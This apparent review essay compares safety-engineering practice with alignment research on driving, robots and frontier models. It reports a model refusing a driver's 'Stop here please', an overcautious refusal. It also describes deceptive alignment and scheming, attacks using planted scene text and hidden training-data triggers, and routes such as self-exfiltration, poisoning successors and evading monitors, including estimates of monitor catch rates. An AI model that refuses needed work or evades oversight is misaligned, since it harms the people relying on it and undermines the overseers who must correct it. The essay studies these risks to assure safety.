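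According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), the standard ISO 26262 was designed for deterministic software and operating limits that engineers fix in advance. ISO/PAS 8800, the newer document on AI, states what developers must achieve but not how they can verify it. Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, asks whether the usual definition of a safety case is broken, because it refers to "a given operating environment" and real environments are changing and incompletely defined.

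Nobody can write a requirement for "tidy the kitchen" as complete as SMIRK's rule for braking, because whether the robot should throw away half a sandwich, for example, depends on whether somebody still wants it. Engineers can write prohibitions, such as a limit on force near people, and test each one, but a robot could obey them all and still do something its owner did not want.

A model's behaviour can also depend on how someone phrases a request or how a speech recogniser transcribes it. Feakins and colleagues tested this with Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which one program transcribes the driver's words and a language model then selects a driving script. They spoke 30 commands to the system with each of four language models. For the command "slow down and move to the right lane", two models selected a change to the right lane, and GPT-5.2 selected only a change of speed. In the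 run with Claude Opus 4.5, the recogniser returned no text, and the model selected a change to the left lane.

The models' choices matched those of a simple keyword rule in 57% to 70% of cases. This agreement doesn't measure accuracy, because the rule and all four models responded to "Please speed up" with a lane change. Feakins and colleagues wanted to show that dangerous failures can occur, and 30 commands are too few to estimate how often they do.

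The responses were also slow. GPT-5.2 took 3.1 seconds on average from speech to action, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 43 metres. Gemini 3 Flash, which reasons before it answers, took up to 105 seconds. Faster models may fix the delay, but they won't by themselves fix the missing words.

### Which tools of the 2018 survey survived

Xiaowei Huang, who led the 2018 survey on verifying and testing neural networks, turned to language models in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023). Drawing on more than 370 references, he and his colleagues sort the models' weaknesses into inherent problems (such as factual errors), deliberate attacks, and unintended bugs. They then examine which verification and validation methods could still work.

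Methods that analyse a network's weights mostly do not work on language models, because the models are too large. OpenVLA, an open model for controlling robots, has seven billion parameters. That is about 90,000 times as many as the vision transformers on which even the best verification tool often failed to reach an answer.

Text is also harder to verify than images. Slightly brightening every pixel doesn't change an image's meaning, but adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's. Researchers therefore usually consider only changes that replace words with synonyms. If each word in a 20-word sentence has four synonyms, there are $5^{20}$ versions of the sentence, or about 95 trillion. Interval methods can cover them all by drawing a box around the numbers that represent each word and its synonyms. A text version of randomised smoothing hides random words in many copies of a sentence and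 takes a majority vote of the model's outputs. Researchers developed both methods on much smaller language models, and Huang, Ruan and colleagues found a "conspicuous absence" of research on verifying large ones.

The models' size and their use of text also make coverage testing difficult. A language model may answer the same question differently the next time, so passing a test once doesn't guarantee passing it again.

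Searching for failures carried over best to foundation models, since a tester only has to send prompts and read the answers. An unsuccessful search proves little, as with attacks on image classifiers. Huang, Ruan and colleagues cite research suggesting a more basic limit, that some chance of triggering an unwanted behaviour remains as long as attackers can lengthen their prompts.

Run-time monitors are more promising because they check one case at a time and need no proof about the whole model. But it is unclear what counts as an unfamiliar input for a model trained on much of the internet, and outsiders usually can't see the training data to compare inputs against it. Monitoring is easier when the output must meet a definite standard. For example, a compiler can check whether generated code will run, and a conventional controller can check whether a planned movement would break a speed limit.

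### Surveys of cars, robots and embodied agents

Later surveys focus on embodied agents. Wu and colleagues cover driving. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers accidental damage by robots. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers systems ranging from face-recognition locks to humanoid robots, while Li, Yin and colleagues cover only vision-language-action models.

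| Survey | Literature covered | Categories | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kojima and colleagues | Robotics research with and without foundation models | Before deployment, before an incident, after an incident | Too little work on preventing incidents, on realistic contact with people and on flaws in the models themselves |
| Wu and colleagues | January 2020 to January 2026 | Infrastructure, use in the vehicle, practical deployment | Early decisions about data and hardware can lead to failures on the road |
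| Li, Zheng and colleagues | Over 500 papers | Perception, cognition, planning, action and interaction, agentic systems | Each added ability brings new weaknesses, and errors spread from one layer to the next |
| Li, Yin and colleagues | Over 100 references | Attacks and defences, during training or in use | Research is split among communities that rarely draw on each other's work |

The surveys define safety differently. Both Li teams organise their material largely around attackers, which helps a security team but gives little indication of how often a robot will accidentally injure someone. Li, Yin and colleagues also report that most published studies of attacks and defences use OpenVLA as their main target, so the results may not hold for other designs.

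Kojima and colleagues leave malicious use aside and are the most explicit about what happens after an accident. In a factory, they argue, someone can press the emergency stop and the problem is over. In a home or a café, the people and the robot have to carry on afterwards. Stopping can also add to the harm, for example if a robot freezes while lifting a patient out of bed. Kojima and colleagues therefore want ordinary robots to be able to check an injured person's vital signs, call an ambulance or stop bleeding with a bandage. This goes well beyond a safe fallback in engineering, which usually means that the machine does nothing.

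New surveys are still appearing quickly. *SoK* (2026) covers the security and privacy of robots built on foundation models. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) follow such models from design to deployment. They had Claude Opus 5.5 search the literature, extract figures and draft text, and verified every claim against the cited papers.

Philip Koopman's book *Embodied AI Safety* (2025) is a guide for people who build or assess embodied AI systems, with robotaxis as its main example. In a summary for the Embedded Online Conference, also titled *Embodied AI Safety*, he says everyone in the field needs to understand safety engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning, and human-computer interaction. He says in the Center for Auto Safety's *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman* that many robotaxi problems came from teams that were weak in one of these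 four subjects.

Koopman also wants engineers to define safety as satisfying many separate constraints rather than as minimising total risk. For example, a robotaxi fleet might halve road deaths and still be unacceptable if its cars regularly drove past stopped school buses. This approach suits foundation models fairly well because engineers can write and test individual constraints without a complete specification, though they may still omit the most important one.

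### Objects that aren't there, and objects that are

Vision-language models sometimes *hallucinate*, or describe things that are not in an image. Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, measured this with 1,000 daytime street scenes from Boston. They asked three models to list every car, bus, truck, bicycle, motorcycle, pedestrian and traffic light that met certain rules. Two people labelled the images by the same rules and checked each other's work.

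If $G$ is the list of real objects and $L$ is the model's list, the error rate for an image is

$$\frac{|L \setminus G| + |G \setminus L|}{|G \cup L|}.$$

The error rate is the number of invented and overlooked objects divided by the number of objects in the scene and the model's output combined, counting matched objects once. Suppose a scene contains two cars and a pedestrian, and the model outputs a car and a bus. It has invented the bus and overlooked one car and the pedestrian. The combined list has four entries, so the error rate is 75%.

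| Model | Lists without any error | Average error rate | Objects invented | Objects overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (open model) | 7.8% | 73% | 1,418 | 2,862 |
| GPT-4o | 22.9% | 51% | 154 | 2,123 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 28.7% | 41% | 252 | 1,591 |

All three models missed more objects than they invented, and missing an object is the more dangerous mistake at a crossing. The instruction to leave out anything not clearly visible may have made omissions more likely, but Mahawatta Dona and colleagues didn't compare other wordings. The models are also old, so the figures are more useful for demonstrating the method than for judging current performance.

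The same team tested a run-time check that needs no human labels. LLaVA described each image five times, and GPT-4o judged whether the later answers supported the first. The check caught 305 of 310 wrong answers but also rejected 633 of 690 correct ones. A car that relied on it would have rejected its own perception output in 94% of scenes. Only 78 of LLaVA's answers matched the human labels exactly, so the count of 690 correct answers presumably uses a looser standard.

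Hallucination rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers define the word differently. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues count overlooked objects as hallucinations. Wu and colleagues adopt a scheme that also counts illegal manoeuvres, because the model's output breaks a hard constraint. Under that scheme, a car that correctly detects a red light but plans to drive through it is hallucinating, although an engineer would look for the fault in a different part of the system than if the car had missed the light.

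### Unsafe orders and altered surroundings

*Evaluation of Safety Cognition Capability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested models on several kinds of driving task, including malicious instructions and commands that are easy to misunderstand. InternVL2-8B, an open model, had safety rates of 93% for recognising objects and 98% for recognising scenes. Despite its good perception, it did poorly when malice was indirect or a command was easy to misread, though it resisted openly malicious instructions. At least one smaller model had safety rates close to zero in every scenario, which is a practical problem because a car's computer often has room only for a small model.

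Wu and colleagues cite research in which language models may interpret and carry out commands such as "drive as fast as you can". Kojima and colleagues describe an experiment in which a vision-language model wrote varied and difficult instructions for robots. Leading robot models often failed on these or behaved unsafely, despite doing well on the usual benchmarks. The title of *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) also attributes safety risks to language models used as planners.

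Attackers can also change the surroundings. The surveys report successful attacks that use printed patterns, and others in which an everyday object triggers behaviour that an attacker had hidden in the training data. An object that stays in view can influence every decision during a task. If a model can read, text in the scene can also affect it as an instruction would. Researchers have changed a robot's behaviour by adding the word "Stop" to its camera images. Kojima and colleagues say that standard attacks work less well on the many robot models that choose from a fixed list of movements. They also say that the field has no common measure for comparing results.

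### What becomes of alignment ideas

Some terms mean the same in these surveys as in alignment research. Wu and colleagues, for example, divide alignment into *forward alignment*, which shapes a model's behaviour in training, and *backward alignment*, which checks the result. They report that little research of either kind deals with driving. They also warn that a model can score well on a driving test by using general knowledge instead of what the camera shows.

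Preference training can in principle work for robots as well as chatbots. People compare two recordings of a robot instead of two written answers, and training favours the behaviour they prefer. But Li, Yin and colleagues point out that physical trials are expensive and that a robot can hurt someone while it explores.

Elsewhere, "alignment" is closer to ordinary engineering. Huang, Ruan and colleagues use it for the match between a system and its specification, which engineers would call verification, as well as for agreement with human values. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes "safety alignment" as reinforcement learning that restricts a robot's actions while preserving its general performance. In its usual form, such training looks for the weights that achieve

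$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[\text{task reward}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{safety cost}] \le d.$$

The limit $d$ applies to the average cost. If a collision has a cost of 1 and $d$ is 0.01, the robot is allowed an average of one collision per 100 runs, and breaking a glass counts the same as injuring a person unless somebody assigns them different costs. The developer has to judge how serious each harm is before the formula can help enforce that judgement.

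Alignment researchers treat value conflict as the question of whose values a model should follow when people disagree. The driving literature often focuses instead on rare dilemmas, such as whom to hit in an unavoidable crash. *Evaluation of Safety Cognition Capability* found that several models mostly favoured utilitarian answers, and it recommends models with predictable ethical preferences. Predictable preferences would help an authority assess a car, but they could still be wrong. The law already settles a more common conflict, in which a late passenger wants to break the speed limit.

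The consequences of refusal change the most when a model controls a vehicle. A chatbot that declines a request usually does no physical harm, so developers can accept some unnecessary refusals. In the Talk2Drive experiment, a driver said "Stop here please" and GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist, so the car failed to brake. Feakins and colleagues classify this as a failure of value alignment.

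### Should engineers have to assure a robot's refusals?

A *safety function* is something a system must do to keep risk acceptable, such as cutting the power when someone opens a guard door. Engineers set a requirement and a maximum failure rate for it and collect evidence that it meets both. Refusing a harmful order arguably belongs in this category.

The main reason is that other protections can't detect some harms. A force limit stops a care robot from crushing a hand, but not from handing someone a fatal dose of pills, which takes no force. *open questions in physical ai safety*, a post on a forum for alignment researchers, argues that current work on robots guards against bumps and leaves the foundation model's decisions "entirely unguarded". The post goes too far in calling the problem of bumps solved, as Kojima and colleagues' survey shows, but the pill example shows that the gap exists.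 Koopman (2025) adds that a safety case for an autonomous system is incomplete until it specifies who or what prevents deliberate abuse. If a manufacturer relies on the model's refusals for this, an assessor can reasonably ask how often they fail.

Nobody can yet give a good estimate of how often a robot will obey harmful orders. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 3,000 correct refusals in a row to show with 95% confidence that the robot obeys at most one harmful order in 1,000. Those orders would have to be a random sample of the ones people will actually give, and no such sample exists. People who want to cause harm also try again. If each new wording has an independent 10% chance of getting past the model, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten attempts will succeed. They can also split a harmful task into requests that each seem reasonable. For example, asking a robot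 to put oil in a pan, turn on the stove and leave the room could start a fire.

Like other built-in safeguards, refusal fails when the model misreads the scene. A model that mistakes drain cleaner for lemonade has no reason to refuse to serve it. Refusing too readily is also dangerous, as in the case of the driver who wanted to stop, so any requirement has to limit wrongful refusals as well as wrongful obedience.

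These objections are strong reasons not to rely on refusal to keep the accident rate low, but weaker reasons to leave it out of the safety analysis, because the robot will receive harmful orders either way. The sensible course is to set requirements for refusal and test that the robot both refuses harmful orders and obeys acceptable ones. Until there is better evidence, the risk calculation should assume that refusal prevents few accidents. Commands such as "stop" should bypass the model and go to a conventional controller, which can stop the machine in a way that suits the situation.

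The requirement also has to cover what happens next. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) criticises tests that only record whether a model accepts or refuses an order, and also tests whether the model chooses to recover by itself or hand over to a person. If a child runs into the kitchen while a robot is carrying a pan of hot oil, the robot can't just decline to continue, because it still has to put the pan down somewhere safe or hold it steady until an adult takes over.

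## Safety cases in engineering and at AI developers

A manufacturer that has tested a robot's refusals still has to persuade somebody else that the results are good enough. Engineers do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. AMLAS provides templates for such arguments. AI developers took up the term in 2024, but they mostly use it for a narrower task.

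### From nuclear plants to the Nimrod

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). With a safety case, the regulator sets goals and the operator has to show how the plant meets them. The offshore oil industry, military aviation, carmakers and hospitals later adopted the practice.

British regulators expect operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An operator may leave out a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Let $C$ be the cost, $\Delta p$ the reduction in the probability of an accident, and $H$ the harm from the accident in money. The operator may then refuse the safeguard only if

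$$C > k\,\Delta p\,H,$$

where $k$ is well above 1. Suppose an accident would do £100 million of harm and a safeguard lowers its probability by one percentage point, an expected benefit of £1 million. With $k = 5$, the operator has to install the safeguard if it costs £4 million, but not if it costs £6 million.

Engineers start a safety case when they start designing the system. Early versions list the hazards and the evidence the team will need, so the team can change the design while that is still easy. The team adds test results as they arrive, and reopens the case after accidents or modifications until the system is retired.

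In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod over Afghanistan with everyone on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, said in a speech to the nuclear industry that the aircraft's safety case, which the military had outsourced, declared it safe and missed obvious risks. He blamed a culture of "paper safety", in which people assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and then produced long, obscure documents. His inquiry recommended the name "Risk Cases" instead, but the Ministry of Defence rejected it. Length is still a problem in the offshore industry, where the Hazards Forum reports that safety cases now run to between 400 and 800 pages and that very few of the workers they protect will ever read one.

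### A short case for a pedestrian detector

A safety case divides a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Many engineers draw all this as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which about three quarters of British military aircraft used for their safety cases by 2014. A much shortened case for an emergency brake like SMIRK, with invented test results, could look like this:

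| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The brake is acceptably safe on the roads and in the weather it was designed for |
| Argument | The team found two hazards, a missed pedestrian and braking for a ghost, and controls both |
| Claim about missed pedestrians | The detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres |
| Argument | The pedestrians in the test resemble those the car will meet |
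| Evidence | The detector missed 50 of 1,000 pedestrians in the test |

With 50 misses in 1,000, the true miss rate for people like those in the test is below 6.5% at 95% confidence, so the evidence looks good. Then an assessor notices that every pedestrian in the test was an adult. If one pedestrian in ten on the road is a child, and the detector misses 30% of children, the overall miss rate is

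$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 7.5\%,$$

which is too high. The test result is still correct. The assessor's doubt attacks the sentence that connects it to the claim, and she could find that sentence because somebody had written it down.

The team could now test the detector on children, narrow the top claim to exclude roads near schools, or add a radar brake that stops for any obstacle, the kind of conventional guard that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. A new radar is affordable only if the doubt comes up before the car's design is final. Other doubts concern higher-level parts of the case. If hard braking on ice makes the car skid into oncoming traffic, the list of two hazards is incomplete, and more tests of the detector won't fix that.

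### The version for frontier AI

Two papers from 2024 applied safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, defines a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm if its developer deploys it in a particular setting. The paper focuses on catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and describes four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers consider it safe.

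In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue that both companies and governments should use safety cases. They value the method's flexibility, since nobody yet knows which tests or safeguards will suit future models. They think that developers can already write rudimentary cases, but that cases for future systems will probably require major research breakthroughs, because the models are opaque and people use them for almost anything.

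The UK government's AI Security Institute made safety cases part of its research programme in 2024 and has since published several templates and sketches. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their safety policies.

The simplest of these arguments is inability. A developer lists the abilities a model would need to cause a particular catastrophe, tests for them, and argues that the model lacks at least one. This suits a company with a finished model and a release date, because the company can do all the work after training. It also doesn't require knowing the model's goals.

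### What the engineers object to

Feakins and Habli, of the Institute for Safe Autonomy in York, wrote their critique with Phillip Morgan of the York Law School. They support safety cases for AI, but they object that alignment researchers justify the method by its record in dangerous industries while leaving out much of what engineers do there.

Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the focus on deployment. Clymer and colleagues say their framework deals specifically with deployment decisions, although it could be adapted to training decisions. Feakins and colleagues reply that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, with testing as one step among many, and not because test aircraft haven't crashed. For a language model, those decisions include whether to remove texts about weapons from the training data and whether to adopt a design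 whose reasoning people can't read. Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal from the AI Security Institute to make a separate case for each stage, such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next.

This objection is largely right. Two developers' models might both fail every test of weapons knowledge, one because its developer removed the dangerous texts before training and the other because its developer trained it to refuse. A safety case based only on the tests would treat the models alike, but the second may still have the knowledge, and somebody may find a way to get it out.

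They also object that a 2024 template by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues rests the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. As with the pedestrian detector, the evidence supports the claim only under certain assumptions. If a model fails all 50 hacking tasks in a test, a developer can conclude that it can't carry out a serious attack only by assuming that the tasks are no harder than a real attack, that the testers gave the model suitable tools, and that it was trying. By the rule of three, the developer also has to accept that the model's success rate on such tasks could be as high as 6%. Unless someone writes these assumptions down, an assessor has to guess what they are before she can question them.

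The third objection is that alignment researchers usually begin with a few catastrophes, while engineers begin with a broad search for everything that could cause harm. Engineers then eliminate the hazards they can, reduce the others, and record who accepted the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could do billions of dollars of damage, and who decides. A model that flatters its users might harm them psychologically without causing damage on that scale.

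A developer may reasonably limit a document to catastrophes, but a narrow search can miss ways they could happen. Anthropic published its first full risk report in February 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company later admitted that this report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate their answers. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it changed its assessment for February from "very low" to "low" and said that similar unknown problems were now more likely. A systematic search of every place where people use the models might have found the gap earlier.

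Feakins and colleagues are less convincing on how to weigh the worst outcomes. They note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would seem to be infinite, and they suggest that the ALARP principle eases the problem. But if $H$ is infinite in the formula above, no safeguard is too expensive, so a developer could never stop adding them. Someone must assign the catastrophe a finite value before the principle can work.

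### Their worked example

Feakins and colleagues also sketch their own case. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Two hazardous events sit below that claim: the model helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and the model is *deceptively aligned*, meaning that it behaves well in training and tests while pursuing a different aim. They group the controls for each event into those used during development, at deployment and after deployment, and cite published research as evidence for each group. Engineers can also state how confident they are in a claim and mark the parts that still need work.

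This structure answers the objection about deployment, because a reader can see if the branch for development is empty. It is less helpful on deceptive alignment, which Feakins and colleagues admit is defined with less certainty. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, in which extra training reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest a developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. But those rates were measured in tests, and a deceptively aligned model is by definition one that may behave differently elsewhere. Here too, the argument connecting the evidence to the claim is missing, and it is the hardest part to supply.

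### Does the engineering model fit?

Some alignment researchers argue that safety engineering is a poor guide to their problem. An aircraft is hard to assure because it has many parts, but engineers understand each part, and no part changes its behaviour to pass a test. With an advanced model, the danger may come from a single opaque component that can detect when it is being tested. Engineers have some experience of security cases, which deal with human attackers, but Feakins and colleagues stress that safety and security cases have historically been separate and that moving from one to the other is difficult.

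The closest precedent for a model that behaves differently when tested may be Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only then. Investigators exposed this by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. However, people had written that software on purpose, and the pollution could be measured on any drive, whereas a model might misbehave only when a rare opportunity arose.

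The possibility that a model behaves well only in tests weakens test results more than it weakens the engineers' main recommendation. It makes evidence from development more valuable, because the data and rewards that a developer chose don't depend on the model's cooperation. That evidence is still weak, since nobody can reliably tell which kinds of training produce a deceptive model.

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) expects that writing a safety case would impair researchers' judgement, because they would be arguing that a model is safe. A company probably wouldn't stop if it failed to make a good case, so its staff would be under pressure to produce a flattering one. He would prefer a *risk report*, which collects the evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and employees' views. Independent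 experts would review the report.

Greenblatt considers the objection to his proposal that evidence about advanced AI will be sparse and that companies can avoid looking for it. Requiring critics to prove danger would make sparse evidence a reason to go ahead, when it would be a reason to pause if developers had to prove safety. He agrees that developers should have to prove safety, and would include a safety case in the report for reviewers to criticise. But he doubts that a bad safety case would persuade anyone to stop a company.

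Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing paper safety, which engineers have criticised for years, and that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. This is a fair account of the ideal, but a mature industry produced the Nimrod's safety case, and Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases for much the same reason as Greenblatt. AI developers also have no regulator who can refuse them permission to operate, which is what gives safety cases their force in nuclear plants.

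Cotra (2026) goes further than Greenblatt in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, so outside investigators should produce new evidence instead of checking a structured case. On this view, safety cases are premature because the science they would summarise barely exists.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

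Anthropic's reports can test both ideas in practice, because they are structured as safety cases but called risk reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rates the risk that the models' own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers models up to 15 July, including one that only its staff could use, and raises the level to "low". According to SiliconANGLE, the company attributed the change to recent incidents in which its models had carried out cyberattacks during tests.

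The section on misalignment considers eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model that sabotages safety research, poisons the training data of its successors or copies itself to outside computers. The argument estimates the risk from each kind of misalignment roughly as

$$P(\text{present}) \times \text{expected harm if present} \times P(\text{safeguards fail}).$$

| Kind of misalignment | Is it present, and how harmful would it be? | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
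|---|---|---|
| Known | Present, but expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to be present | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain contexts | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Most of this depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without being caught. Anthropic has seen no severe misalignment in its tests or monitoring, but that is reassuring only if the models couldn't have hidden it. If the claim is false, the entries in the middle and right-hand columns can fail together.

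The safeguards also rest on Anthropic's expectation that a misaligned model would make several harmful attempts, many of them where monitors can see them, so that staff would catch at least one in time. If monitors cover 80% of the places where a model could act and detect half of the attempts there, they would catch at least one of ten independent attempts with a probability of $1 - 0.6^{10} \approx 99\%$. If they detect only a tenth, the probability falls to $1 - 0.92^{10} \approx 57\%$. When a single attempt is enough to cause irreversible harm, the probabilities of catching it are 40% and 8%.

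The report meets some of the engineers' objections. It explains how its evidence supports its claims, and one claim concerns how Anthropic trained the models. It also lists its own weaknesses, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In March, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had raised this as its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report. In May, METR (2026) also found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research.

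In October, METR published its review of the August report's misalignment section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agree, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They give less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they aren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

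Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but it removed none, and METR changed none of its conclusions when the company checked the text.

A reviewer can consistently agree with a safety case's conclusion while rejecting much of the support for it. A best guess can rest on whatever evidence is strongest, but assurance requires the argument itself to hold. For example, an engineer who thought a brake was probably fine but didn't trust the tests would not sign the approval.

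In Clymer and colleagues' terms, METR accepts the argument from inability but doubts the argument from trustworthiness. Inability arguments weaken as models improve, and this one may already have been weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from automated research, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

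Engineers would write such a condition into the claim. SMIRK's safety argument applies only up to 70 km/h, and a speedometer shows when the car exceeds that. For a language model, the equivalent limit would be on its ability to evade oversight, which the model might be able to hide from the people measuring it.

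## What each literature cites and leaves out

Feakins and colleagues object that alignment researchers adopted safety cases but left out much of what engineers do with them. This suggests that the two groups don't read enough of each other's work. Their reference lists are a rough way to check.

### Three engineering surveys and four alignment works

If engineers draw on alignment research, their surveys ought to cite some of its best-known agendas and overviews. Four works make a fair test:

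- *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Amodei and colleagues set out a technical research agenda
- *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey by Everitt, Lea and Hutter of research on AI with general abilities
- *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), in which Hubinger and colleagues describe deceptive alignment
- *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), in which Hendrycks and colleagues list alignment among four research problems

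A survey can't cite a work that didn't exist yet, so the totals count only those that did.

| Survey | Amodei | Everitt | Hubinger | Hendrycks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashmore and colleagues, 2019 | No | No | Too late | Too late | 0 of 2 |
| Huang and colleagues, 2020 revision | Yes | No | No | Too late | 1 of 3 |
| Mohseni and colleagues, 2022 revision | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 of 4 |

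The three surveys contain three of nine possible citations to the three selected works. This sample is far too small to give a general rate, and a different choice of works could change the total. For example, adding *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for reinforcement learning, changes the count to four of twelve, because only Mohseni and colleagues cite it.

A survey may also cite alignment work without drawing much on it. Huang and colleagues cite Amodei and colleagues, along with two other works, in a paragraph on distribution shift, for the idea that engineers should identify inputs on which a network deserves little confidence. This is the part of the agenda closest to what Huang and colleagues were already studying. Mohseni and colleagues use the alignment literature more deliberately. They started their search from both *Concrete Problems* and *AI Safety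 Gridworlds* and from ISO 26262 and related work, because they wanted to find goals that engineers and machine-learning researchers share.

Ashmore and colleagues cite 184 works. Their section on related surveys covers surveys of deep learning, interpretability, verification and safe reinforcement learning, as well as the survey by Huang and colleagues. It includes no alignment surveys, although Everitt's had been available for about a year.

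Tambon and colleagues' search method shows how a survey can unintentionally miss a literature. They searched for papers from 2015 to September 2020 using terms for machine learning, safety-critical systems and certification, and narrowed the certification terms with words such as "automotive", "pilot" and "avionic". They searched only titles, abstracts and keywords, because full-text searches returned too many irrelevant results, such as a thesis whose author certified that he had written it himself. A paper on whether a general-purpose model pursues the wrong goal would rarely match all these terms. Tambon and colleagues still come close to the subject when they discuss SOTIF, the standard on hazards that arise without a fault, and remark that an algorithm can work as its developers trained it to but not as they intended.

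### Do alignment researchers cite the engineers?

There is less evidence on whether AI safety papers cite the engineering surveys. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) counts papers in subfields such as value alignment, reward hacking and distribution shift, and lists eight general surveys of AI safety. The list includes Amodei's and Everitt's surveys but omits Huang's and Ashmore's, which were both available by then. It does include some engineering work, namely a survey of machine-learning testing and an article called *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*.

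Juric and colleagues also left verification out of their count of AI safety research, although it is central to the engineering surveys. They had adjusted each search until about 90% of the results were relevant, and they omitted verification only because no search for verifiability came close enough to that figure.

In a later review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) started part of their search from 11 influential papers, including the Bosch paper on perception networks by Willers and colleagues. They also cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*.

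### What the larger studies measured

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh asked whether research on AI safety is mainly about existential risk. On 1 November 2023 they found 2,666 papers by searching two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, and another 117 by following references from 11 starting points. After screening, they kept 383 papers and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group was noise and outliers, such as wrong labels or corrupted images. The smallest was undesirable behaviour, which includes systems modifying themselves, tampering with their reward or resisting correction.

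The review concludes that AI safety naturally extends older work on the safety of technology. The topics do overlap, but the review's method makes this conclusion more likely. One of the three main search terms was "robust", which brings in many papers on ordinary statistical problems. The review also largely excludes preprints and online forums, where alignment researchers publish much of their work. Engineers are probably under-represented too, because the screening removed papers that dealt with a single application and had no wider lessons, and much research on cars and aircraft is of that kind. The review also can't show whether the groups read each other's work, since people can study the same problem independently.

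Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured contact directly, but between AI safety and AI ethics, the field concerned with fairness, accountability and present social harms. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from 102,329 presented at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 were only about safety, 2,959 only about ethics and 609 about both. They found that 83.1% of co-author pairs were two people in the same field.

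For this figure, Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship rather than citations because they consider citations a noisy sign of intellectual influence. A safety researcher who often cites ethics papers but writes only with other safety researchers therefore looks completely isolated.

The figure also seems to leave out the people most likely to connect the fields. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links are with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' links are within ethics. For every link between the fields there are then $0.735/0.265 \approx 2.77$ links within safety and $0.682/0.318 \approx 2.14$ within ethics. The share of links within a field is

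$$\frac{2.77 + 2.14}{2.77 + 2.14 + 1} \approx 83.1\%,$$

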